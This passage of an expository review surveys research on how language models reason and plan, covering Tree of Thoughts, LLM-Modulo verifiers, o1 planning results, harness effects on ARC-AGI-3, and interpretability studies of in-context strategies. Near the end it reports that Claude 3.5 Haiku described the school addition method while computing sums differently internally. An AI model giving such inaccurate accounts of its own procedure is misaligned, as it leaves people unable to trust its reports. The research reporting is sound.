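On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. Around 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first equation, and a model that simply continues from a bad first equation can't recover. When the program kept only the best state in each round, rather than the best five, success fell to 45%.

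The search still depended on good suggestions. When the weaker GPT-3.5 both made the suggestions and judged them, the search solved 19% of the games. It solved 64% with GPT-4 suggesting and GPT-3.5 judging, and 31% with the roles swapped. The gains were also much smaller on problems that GPT-4 could already do, with accuracy on grade-school word problems rising from 86% to 90%.

Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for small crosswords, which take more steps. The model filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 20% when the program couldn't go back to an earlier state. The model's judgements caused some failures. For example, it mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda", and such mistakes led the program to abandon promising grids. When the program ignored these judgements, it generally performed worse, but it found solutions to three puzzles that the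 normal search had missed.

In Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues picked the search algorithm for each task in advance instead of leaving the choice to the model. The paper therefore doesn't show that a program can select a suitable strategy for an unfamiliar problem.

### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues are critical of Tree of Thoughts, which they see as a way to generate varied prompts that someone has to design anew for each kind of problem. They also found that GPT-4's own criticisms in the game of 24 were often wrong. Any guarantee of a correct answer comes from a program that checks the arithmetic.

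Their alternative, LLM-Modulo, uses the model to propose plans and outside programs, called critics, to check them. The model writes a complete plan, and a translation step, which a language model can also do, puts the plan into a form the critics can process. "Hard" critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it. "Soft" critics assess qualities such as style, and may be language models. If the plan passes every hard critic, the system returns it. If not, another program combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan.

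For example, three blocks might start with C on top of A, and B by itself on the table. The goal is a single stack with A on B and B on C. The model's first plan might begin by picking up A, which the critic would reject because C is on top of it. The next plan might remove C, put A on B, and then try to pick up B. The critic would reject that too, since A is now on B. A third plan removes C, puts B on C and then puts A on B, which works. Each half of the goal is easy to achieve alone, but doing them in the wrong order blocks the rest. Kambhampati and colleagues think models handle this kind of interaction badly.

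A critic can simply reject a plan, point out one error, list every error or suggest a repair. After a simple rejection, the model still chooses what to try next, so the program controls only when to stop. A critic that suggests a repair does part of the planning itself. The program can also vary its prompts to get different kinds of plans from the model, which is closer to choosing a strategy.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a critic, a program that checks plans, accuracy reached 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on a set of delivery problems, but only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld. The critic was as accurate on Mystery Blocksworld as on the ordinary problems, but the model rarely wrote a plan worth repairing. The loop returns only plans that are correct under the critic's rules, but it isn't guaranteed to find one.

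Kambhampati and colleagues accept that conventional planners can guarantee more than this on problems like Blocksworld and are far faster. They keep the language model because a planner needs a formal description of the whole problem, while many real requests mix firm constraints with loosely stated wishes. They tested the idea on a benchmark of travel requests, where the best prompting methods with GPT-3.5 met all the requirements only 0.7% of the time. Ten rounds of feedback raised the rate about sixfold. For newer models on the same benchmark, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports increases of 15.56% for GPT-4o and 20.56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most requests still went unsolved in these tests, so checking helped a good deal but didn't make up for weak proposals.

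### Reasoning models and the remaining case for a verifier

Later in 2024, the same research group tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). With no outside help, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems. The best of the earlier models had solved 62.6%. On Mystery Blocksworld, where none of those models had reached 5%, o1-preview solved 52.8%. When the researchers replaced the names with random strings that couldn't have appeared in its training data, it still solved 37.3%.

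These results make it hard to maintain the unqualified claim that such models can't plan by themselves. Valmeekam and colleagues describe o1 as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers. But they could only guess at o1's design, and they suspected that a separately trained process might be steering its private reasoning. The test therefore couldn't show whether a single policy had produced the results by itself.

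They still argue for an outside verifier because o1 could not guarantee correct plans. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, its accuracy fell to 23.63%. On 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans, which were necessarily wrong, for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every standard test problem in about an eighth of a second. Adding a verifier to o1 improved its accuracy and ensured that the system returned only correct plans.

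A verifier helps less with the impossible goals. It would reject every false plan, but rejecting a thousand plans doesn't prove that none exists. A program would have to search exhaustively or find a proof to establish that, and LLM-Modulo does neither. The guarantee argument is strongest where a program can check an answer quickly and a wrong answer has serious consequences. It also supports a weaker claim than the name of this view suggests, because a model that needs its finished plans checked may not need a separate controller to direct its reasoning.

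### Comparisons at equal computing cost

The jump from 4% to 74% in the Game of 24 comes from comparing one attempt with a search that used nearly a hundred times as much text. A fairer test gives each method the same amount of computation. The simplest alternative to search is independent sampling, in which the model makes many separate attempts and either a vote picks the most common answer or a verifier picks one that passes a check.

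Yao and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind. A hundred independent chains of thought used about 6,700 tokens per game, and Tree of Thoughts used about 5,500. The most common answer among the hundred chains was right in 9% of games. At least one chain was right in 49% of games, which is the score a perfect verifier would achieve by choosing among them. Tree of Thoughts solved 74%, but it cost $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47 for the hundred chains.

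The 40-point gap between 9% and 49% came entirely from how the system picked an answer, because a verifier can pick out a correct answer even when correct answers are too rare to win a vote. The tree search gained another 25 points by using its tokens on the more promising first equations. Independent chains can't do this, since each one starts from the beginning and makes the same plausible-looking mistakes.

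Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with search in a single text in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small transformers from scratch on Countdown and on hard Sudoku puzzles with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. For each type of puzzle, one model learned from depth-first search traces, much like the models trained on streams of search, and wrote a single long search. Another learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts. Qin and colleagues matched the two by number of arithmetic operations.

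Counting operations instead of tokens matters because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of 4,000 tokens involves about 8 million pairs. Ten separate texts of 400 tokens have the same total length but involve only about 800,000 pairs. A single long search therefore takes more operations per token than several short ones.

With equal compute, independent attempts did consistently better on Countdown, and the single search did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to search depth. A Countdown solution has three steps. If a model got each step right half the time, one attempt in eight would succeed, and ten attempts would have about a 74% chance of containing a correct answer. A Sudoku solution fills about 60 cells. A model that got each cell right nine times in ten would complete the grid only about once in 550 attempts, so repairing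 a mistake is much better than starting again.

The quality of the traces mattered too. The depth-first program behind the Countdown traces solved only 57% of the problems, and the model that imitated it tended to struggle on the same ones. Enlarging this model from 3 million to 144 million weights didn't improve it, but the model trained on solutions improved with size and solved most problems in fewer than ten attempts. The program behind the Sudoku traces solved nearly every puzzle, so models that imitated it still had room to improve.

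Qin and colleagues then tried to improve the Countdown search. Training on a mixture of 32 strategies helped, but the model still fell short of independent attempts. When they removed one intermediate step from each trace, so that the model had to work it out inside a forward pass, it did about as well as independent attempts. A good part of the original disadvantage therefore came from writing down steps that the network could have done without writing. Reinforcement learning raised the searching model's accuracy to nearly 70%, while the attempts of the model that made independent attempts became so alike that making more of them helped less.

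Both methods in this study had a perfect check on the answer, which is easy to provide for Countdown and Sudoku but much harder for an essay or an informal proof. Without a reliable check, independent sampling must rely on a vote or another model's evaluation, and voting can do poorly, as its 9% success rate in the game of 24 shows. The networks were also tiny, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for coding and mathematics.

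Neither study compared all three methods, because Qin and colleagues didn't test a tree search run by an outside program and Yao and colleagues didn't test a model trained to write its own search. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the many systems that have followed Tree of Thoughts and conclude that outside search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and programming. They cite typical gains of 10–40% there over a model that makes one attempt, choosing the most probable token at each step. Any method that made many attempts would probably achieve some of that gain. Wei, Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation they use in a standard form, and Cai and colleagues likewise list comparisons at equal computing budgets among the field's main open problems.

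### The same model in two harnesses

More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. As of July 2026, the highest score was 30.16%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

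In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the difference. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it has chosen to write for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

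| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so each turn the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth as many output tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

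The software around the model made more difference than the amount of reasoning, but neither harness proposes a move, ranks the options or tells the model when to explore. The adapter changes what the model can read about its own past, and the model still has to choose its strategy. By the definition used here, the adapter is memory, not a controller, so the gap does not support outside control. If anything, the 99.9% result counts against the view that a program must choose the steps, at least in games of this kind.

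The result does support the more modest claim that the software around a policy affects how capable it looks, because that software determines what stays in its context. When the software discarded the model's reasoning, the model looked far less capable of sustained exploration than it was. Part of the problem may be that Astra's own notes were a poor substitute for the full record, although ARC Prize was struck by how precise and compact they were. The scores at the "none" setting also suggest that the loss of private reasoning isn't the whole explanation. There should be little private reasoning to keep at that setting, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points.

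Outsiders can't see the reasoning state that the adapter preserves, which limits what anyone can conclude from this. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it defended this choice when OpenAI published its July results. ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both setups. Comparing scores across the two is misleading, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. A test of outside control would have to keep the memory the same and add a program that selects the model's next experiment.

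In a third harness, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting how patrols would move. An ordinary program carried out the search, with the reliability that supporters of outside control want, but the policy wrote that program for this particular game and chose when to use it. The example therefore only slightly weakens the claim that one policy can select its own procedures.

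### Choosing how long to reason

Companies also have to decide how much reasoning to use for each request, because long reasoning wastes time and money on easy questions. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it used a router, a separate component that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. It was a fully separate controller, since it chose a model before that model had read the request.

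Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, combined direct answering and extended reasoning in one set of weights. A user or developer could turn the reasoning on or off and limit its length. Three months later, the Qwen team dropped the combined mode and released a separate model for each, saying that separate training gave better quality. This is some evidence that the two behaviours interfered with each other in training, but it comes from one team and one generation of models. Other developers kept them together. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an adaptive mode in which the model determines whether a request needs extended reasoning and how much.

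A router makes the choice in GPT-5, a person makes it in Qwen3, and the policy makes it in the adaptive mode. A person also chose Astra's effort levels on ARC-AGI-3. Adaptive models show that a separate router isn't necessary, but not that a model chooses as well as a good router would. Testing that would require comparing the two on the same requests with the same total compute.

All of this concerns the length of the reasoning, not its method. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview took about 40 seconds on average for a Blocksworld problem, 83 seconds for the disguised version and 111 seconds for the version with random names. The underlying problems were the same, and Fast Downward took 0.12 seconds on each version, so o1-preview evidently adjusted its effort to how hard a problem was for it. It might have been running the same procedure more slowly, repeating failed attempts or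 translating the strange names before it began to plan. The times can't distinguish these possibilities, just as a longer text for 4, 7, 8 and 8 wouldn't reveal whether the search was depth-first or breadth-first.

Qin and colleagues' two puzzles would better test whether a model can choose how to reason. With equal compute, making several fresh attempts works better on Countdown, while backtracking to repair a mistake works better on Sudoku, so a policy that could tell the puzzles apart would gain from switching methods. They propose training a single model to make that choice. The test would be to give such a model both puzzles with the same token limit, without naming a method, and see whether it restarts on Countdown and backtracks on Sudoku.

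## Whether networks contain distinct procedures or a blend of heuristics

Suppose a single model restarted on Countdown and backtracked on Sudoku. It might have learned two procedures and a way to choose between them, or a single rough heuristic that happens to suit both puzzles, such as starting again whenever little work would be lost. The model's written reasoning would look the same either way, so researchers have to examine the network itself.

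A network has a switch if it runs different procedures on different inputs, as in the designs of Bai and colleagues, which test the data before choosing a method. In a weighted mixture, the network runs several procedures on every input and takes a weighted average of their answers. A network may also contain no complete procedures, only many heuristics, which are simple rules that are each right some of the time and together usually give the right answer.

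### What counts as evidence

Matching outputs are the weakest evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm, because different methods can give the same outputs, as ridge regression and a gradient step did on one small dataset. Testing on many inputs helps, but it rules out only the alternatives someone has thought of.

A probe that recovers an algorithm's intermediate values from the network's activations gives better evidence that the network runs that algorithm. If a network adds a list of numbers from left to right, for example, its activations should contain the running total. But a probe may also recover information that the network doesn't use.

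In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight language models with 4 to 27 billion weights. They placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed the models the words in the order a random walk visited them. As the walk grew longer, the models' internal representations came to mirror the grid, with similar representations for neighbouring words. The models could usually name a valid next word when continuing the walk. They did much worse when the walk was in a user's message and the answer came a few tokens later, although their representations mirrored the grid about equally well.

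In a harder test, the prompt added examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and asked the model to apply it to a new word. The models mostly failed, reaching only about 40% even on the smaller grids. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so trouble with learning the rule can't fully explain the failures. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert". It would have been wrong to conclude from the grid in the activations that the model was navigating by it. The best closed reasoning models they tested, which could write long chains of thought, had some success but were unreliable.

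The strongest evidence comes from changing an internal value and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Consider a network that receives four items and has to say whether the statements "the first two items are equal" and "the last two items are equal" have the same truth value. One candidate algorithm evaluates each statement separately and then compares the results. Suppose the first statement is true and the second is false, so the right answer is "no". If an experimenter replaces the stored value of the first statement with the value from an input where that statement is false, the answer should become "yes", because both stored values are now false. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is called interchange intervention accuracy.

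### A mapping that can fit anything

Researchers have to know where the network stores the value before they can swap it. The value is usually spread over many neurons, so they train an alignment map, an invertible function that rearranges the activations and puts the value in a known place. They swap the contents of that place, reverse the map and let the network continue. Most studies allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not transform them in more complicated ways.

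Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, for any network that solves a task perfectly and any algorithm for that task, there is a map that aligns the two. The most important condition is that each layer's activations retain all the information about the input. A flexible enough map can then identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to produce the required output. The map itself computes the algorithm, much as the trained encoder may have done in the random networks that Lewandowski and colleagues showed to be universal.

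The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on a task in which a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores one variable, the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, even untrained models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100% of swaps. The 410-million-weight model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect alignment throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

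*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates this theorem to an older philosophical argument that almost any physical system can be described as carrying out almost any computation. Philosophers had assumed that stricter requirements, such as causal ones, would avoid this conclusion. The theorem suggests that a causal requirement isn't enough if any mapping is allowed.

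Intervention can still be useful, because the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The experiments with linear maps also separated trained models from untrained ones, as a useful test should. But linear maps are informative only if networks store the relevant values linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. A sensible precaution is to apply the same kind of map to an untrained network. If that network also passes, passing is weak evidence about what the trained one learned.

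An experimenter can also avoid the problem by copying the whole output of an existing part of the network from a run on one input into a run on another. This method uses no trained map, so nothing outside the network can carry out the algorithm. Some of the most convincing studies of small models use it.

### Stored tasks or a general method

Garg and colleagues' regression network learned a general method from 10,000 training tasks, although it could have memorised them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied when transformers learn a general method instead of memorising. They trained transformers on linear regression with eight inputs and noisy outputs. Each training sequence used a coefficient vector from a fixed set of M vectors, and they varied M from small numbers to about a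 million.

For such training data, the best possible predictor is the Bayesian average over the stored vectors:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where E_i is the total squared error of vector i on the examples in the context and σ² is the variance of the noise. This memorising predictor does badly on tasks unlike the stored ones, while ridge regression is the best predictor when tasks can be anywhere.

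Suppose the model has one input variable and the only stored slopes are 0.5 and 1.5. For the pairs (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8), the total squared errors of the two slopes are 1.13 and 1.53. With a noise variance of 0.25, their weights are 0.69 and 0.31, so the memorising predictor gives a slope of 0.81. Ridge regression with the matching penalty gives 0.91. With many more examples from a line of slope 0.96, ridge regression would approach 0.96, while the memorising predictor would approach 0.5, the nearer of its two stored slopes.

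Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences from each task while keeping the number of tasks the same. Below roughly 16,000 tasks, this encouraged memorising. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it moved the networks closer to ridge regression. The second result is surprising because training rewards accuracy on the training tasks, where the memorising predictor is by definition better.

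Raventós and colleagues describe the change as an algorithmic phase transition. The change is between networks trained on different data, though, so it doesn't show that a single network switches methods when its input changes. The evidence also comes from comparing outputs, so it can't establish whether a network in the middle of the range contains both methods, or how it combines them.

### An average weighted by fit and simplicity

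Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for the whole range. If M is the memorising predictor's output and G is the output of the generalising predictor (ridge regression, in this case), they model the network's output as

$$\text{output} = s(\eta)\,M + (1 - s(\eta))\,G, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

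where s is the function 1/(1 + e^−η), which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. N is the number of training steps and D the number of training tasks. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data, and the last term is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants α, β and γ have to be fitted to the network's behaviour.

The two predictors count equally when η is 0, and the memorising predictor gets 88% of the weight when η is 2. In the example with two stored slopes, the memorising predictor would give 2.43 for a query of 3 and the other would give 2.74, so with η at 2 the network's answer would be about 2.47.

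Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and measuring the size of the result. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, this complexity penalty outweighs the advantage of memorising, and the network generalises. That advantage grows with further training, and the network eventually memorises unless there are very many tasks. This explains the earlier finding that networks can learn a general method and later lose it.

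With three constants fitted across 11 training runs, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions, and it did about as well on two other kinds of task. It also predicted that the time until memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, which held in most of the range tested.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold, because they found that even with many tasks, a network slowly drifts towards memorising as training continues. They suggest that the threshold may be the point where this drift takes longer than anyone has trained the network. Only longer training runs can settle this, and it may not matter much in practice.

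This is a weighted mixture whose weights depend on how long the network has trained and on how many tasks, so a given network uses the same weights for every sequence. The context determines how much each stored task counts within the memorising predictor, but it doesn't affect the balance between memorising and generalising. The formula describes the network's outputs and was fitted without examining its parameters, so it is possible that no part of the network computes M or G by itself.

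### Four strategies and their circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the computation inside two-layer transformers to find out whether such strategies correspond to separate mechanisms. The transformers were trained to predict sequences from K different Markov chains, each with ten states. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

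A network can predict the next state by counting single states or pairs of consecutive states. In the sequence A B A B A B A, a network that counts single states would predict A, the most common state, while one that counts pairs would predict B, which has followed A every time. In either case, the network can apply the counts directly, which works for any chain, or use them to identify one of the K training chains and look up that chain's stored probabilities. This gives four strategies, and the networks showed all four, depending on K and on how long they had trained.

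Gibson and colleagues replaced the information passing along each internal connection with its average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed a different circuit for each strategy. The circuit that generalises from pairs is an induction head, a well-known two-step mechanism. The first attention layer attaches a record of the previous state to each state. The second layer finds earlier places where that record matches the present state and retrieves the state that followed.

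The circuit that memorises from pairs works differently. It turns each neighbouring pair into a vector and averages the vectors into a single summary of the sequence:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here λ encodes a pair, φ is the summary (a "task vector"), and ψ combines it with the current state to predict the next one. When the researchers inserted the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B into the network while it processed a sequence from chain A, the network predicted according to chain B. They moved the entire output of an attention layer and did not use a trained map, so the result doesn't have the weakness that Sutter and colleagues identified.

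This experiment shows that the context can select which stored table of probabilities a fixed network uses, but the procedure for using the table stays the same. The choice between procedures happened mostly during training. At K = 94, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same chains from different random starting points. Some formed an induction head early, and the rest hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps.

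They explain the split as a race. Suppose a network's prediction is approximately

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

where a and b are two developing circuits. If circuit a predicts better early on, training raises its weight ϑ. A circuit's share of the learning signal is proportional to its weight, so at ϑ = 0.9 circuit b gets only a ninth as much as a. A small early lead can therefore decide which circuit develops, even if the other would have ended up better. Two interventions supported this account. Slowing the development of the generalising circuit roughly doubled the number of chains needed before it won. Helping the memorising circuit, by giving the network the identity of the chain, raised that number about tenfold.

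The study's theory of training describes a weighted mixture, but the result is close to a switch between generalising and memorising that separates one trained network from another. With intermediate numbers of chains, up to an estimated 7,000, a single network first generalises and later memorises, but this change comes from further training, not from a different input.

### Strategies that share parts

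Strategies that compete can also depend on each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two characters with their labels, followed by a third character of the same class as one of them. The network could copy the label from the matching pair, or it could retrieve the character's usual label from training and check that this label appeared in the context.

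Swapping the two labels shows which strategy dominates. If a character had label 24 in training but has label 25 in the context, a network that uses the context answers 25, while one that relies on memory answers 24. The networks first answered from the context and eventually from memory, with a long period in between when both strategies were present.

Singh and colleagues found that the second layer hardly changed during this transition. When they combined the final second layer with first layers saved at earlier points in training, the network behaved much as it had at each of those points. The change in behavior therefore came from the first layer, whose attention heads first attended to the previous token, as in an induction head, and later to their own position. The two strategies shared the second layer, and the slow development of the memory strategy seems to have helped the context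 strategy form.

This makes it hard to count the procedures in a network. The two strategies behave differently, giving opposite answers when the labels are swapped, but they are implemented as two versions of one circuit. Someone looking for a separate module for each procedure could miss both.

### Several mechanisms in one trained network

The studies so far mostly compare different networks or different stages of training. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports several mechanisms in one network at one time. The task uses groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as the hours on a clock under addition. Each sequence lists facts such as "kc = f", and the network then has to give the result of another combination. The letters stand for different elements in every sequence, so the network can't memorise what any letter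 means.

They trained a four-layer transformer on these sequences and then built sets of problems that each contained the facts needed for a particular way of finding the answer:

| Mechanism | What the context provides | Accuracy with 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The same fact | 100% |
| Commutative copying | The same fact in the other order | 99% |
| Identity recognition | A fact showing that one element leaves others unchanged | 100% |
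| Cancellation | Facts that rule out the other answers | 92% |
| Associativity | Facts that give the answer when chained together | 56.5% |

Cancellation works because, in a group, if x combined with b is g, then x combined with any other element can't be g.

High accuracy on these sets is only evidence from outputs, so Todd and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible. For copying, they took each attention head's output on a problem where copying was possible and inserted it into the network's run on a problem where copying was impossible. One of the 32 heads raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other raised it by more than 0.08. The same head was also the main one responsible for commutative copying, with a smaller effect of 0.48.

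When the context contained both the exact fact and the reversed one, the head attended to the exact fact. When the exact fact was missing, it attended to the reversed one. The same fixed weights can therefore produce an answer in either of two ways, depending on the input. This requires no separate part to choose between them, because the exact fact gets a higher attention score. When the researchers added a second copy of the fact with a wrong answer, the head attended to both copies and raised the probability of both answers. So the same head can select one fact when it matches better and combine two when they match equally well.

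Commutative copying is also a heuristic in the strict sense. In some groups, the order of the elements matters, so the reversed fact may give the wrong answer. More than 97% of the time, the head promoted whatever answer it attended to, even when that answer was wrong.

Of the small-model studies described here, this one gives the best evidence that a single network can switch between mechanisms depending on its input. But the mechanisms are short. Copying takes one lookup, and the network was much weaker at associativity, the mechanism that requires chaining facts together. The study doesn't show that a network could switch between two long procedures, such as depth-first and breadth-first search.

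### A learned variable for the strategy

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, took a different approach to longer solutions. Instead of looking for a switch in a trained model, they tried to build one that reproduces the model's behaviour. They first trained a base model on six kinds of algorithmic problem, each with three possible strategies. For 3x + 6 = 21, one strategy subtracts 6 first and another divides by 3 first. They then split the model's distribution over solutions y to a problem x into two parts:

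$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \int r_\phi(z \mid x)\; g_\phi(y \mid x, z)\, dz$$

The router r gives a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, and the generator g produces a solution given the problem and z. If the method works, z should represent the strategy.

Standard training for such models minimises

$$-\log p_\phi(y \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\xi(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p_\phi(z \mid x, y)\bigr)$$

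where q is an extra network that guesses z from the finished solution. The first term is small when the new model gives high probability to the base model's solutions. The second measures how far the guesses are from the correct distribution of z given the problem and solution.

But the generator starts as a copy of the base model, so it can already produce the right distribution of solutions without z. If it ignores z, a solution contains no information about z, and q is optimal when it outputs the router's distribution. Both terms are then at their minimum, so the objective gives no incentive to encode information in z. In the experiments, the generator generally did not use z.

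Altabaa and Lafferty changed the objective to emphasise tokens that the base model finds hard to predict. In a solution of 3x + 6 = 21, the first new step is uncertain because it depends on the strategy, while much of what follows is nearly fixed. Surprisal, which is minus the natural logarithm of a token's probability, is 0.69 when two continuations are equally likely and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99%. Weighting tokens in proportion to surprisal gives the uncertain token about 69 times as much influence as the predictable one, so z becomes useful mainly if it helps predict the strategy.

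With this change, z came to represent strategies. The test was to draw a value of z for one problem, use it on another of the same kind, and check whether the model followed the same strategy on both. The new objective did much better on this test than standard training and kept the original mix of solutions. Emphasising the predictable tokens instead made the results worse.

The variable belongs to an adapted copy of the model and got its role from further training, so it doesn't show that the base model had a switch. A program could sort a person's essays by style very accurately even if that person's brain had no switch for style.

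Altabaa and Lafferty found that linear probes could identify the strategy from the base model's hidden states before any router was trained. The probes worked best at positions where the strategy was already affecting the solution. By then the strategy is often visible in the text, so the probes may be detecting what the model has already written rather than a plan it made beforehand.

The training data supports this reading because it paired strategies with problems at random, so nothing in a problem indicated which strategy to use. A base model that has learned this data well gives each strategy a similar probability, and the strategy is chosen only when a token is randomly sampled. The hidden state before that point can't contain the choice. Random assignment also gave the router no chance to learn which strategy suits which problem. A benchmark in which some strategies work better on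 some problems would be a stronger test of selection.

### Planning and arithmetic

Networks trained to play games offer better evidence of one extended procedure running inside the layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network of the chess program Leela without its usual search program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Intervening on activations at the destination squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. These results satisfy both the probe test and the causal test. They show that the network considers a particular line of future moves, but not that it does a full search through many alternatives.

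In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues found something closer to a search in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent's network is recurrent and can process a position several times before it moves. Linear probes recovered the routes the agent would later take and the routes it would push boxes along, and these became more accurate with extra processing. The network extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers edited the activations that represented a route, the agent's behaviour changed to match. Because the probes were linear, the result is less vulnerable to the objection about flexible maps.

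By contrast, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that language models "solve math with a bag of heuristics". On this view, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make answers that fit the pattern more likely. For 36 + 59, one heuristic might favour answers in the nineties and another might favour answers that end in 5. Neither heuristic performs the addition, but 95 is the only answer that fits both.

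Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division when they traced this sum through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One path estimated the size of the answer, another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and later layers combined the two. This looks more like two rough methods running at once than the method taught in schools, though the last-digit path is exact and works for other sums with the same final digits.

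The same study found planning in the same model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it often represented a possible final word before it began the second line. If the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line that ended in a different one. So there is no reason to expect a single answer for a whole network. Looking ahead helps in a game where a bad move can't be undone, and a rhyme is easier to write with the last word in mind, but a few narrow rules are enough to add two-digit numbers. The traces are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues worked with a simplified substitute for the model and said that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and newer models may do arithmetic differently.

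When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had learned to explain addition from human text but added the numbers differently, so its explanation did not reveal the procedure it used.

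## Whether models carry out a stated procedure accurately over many steps

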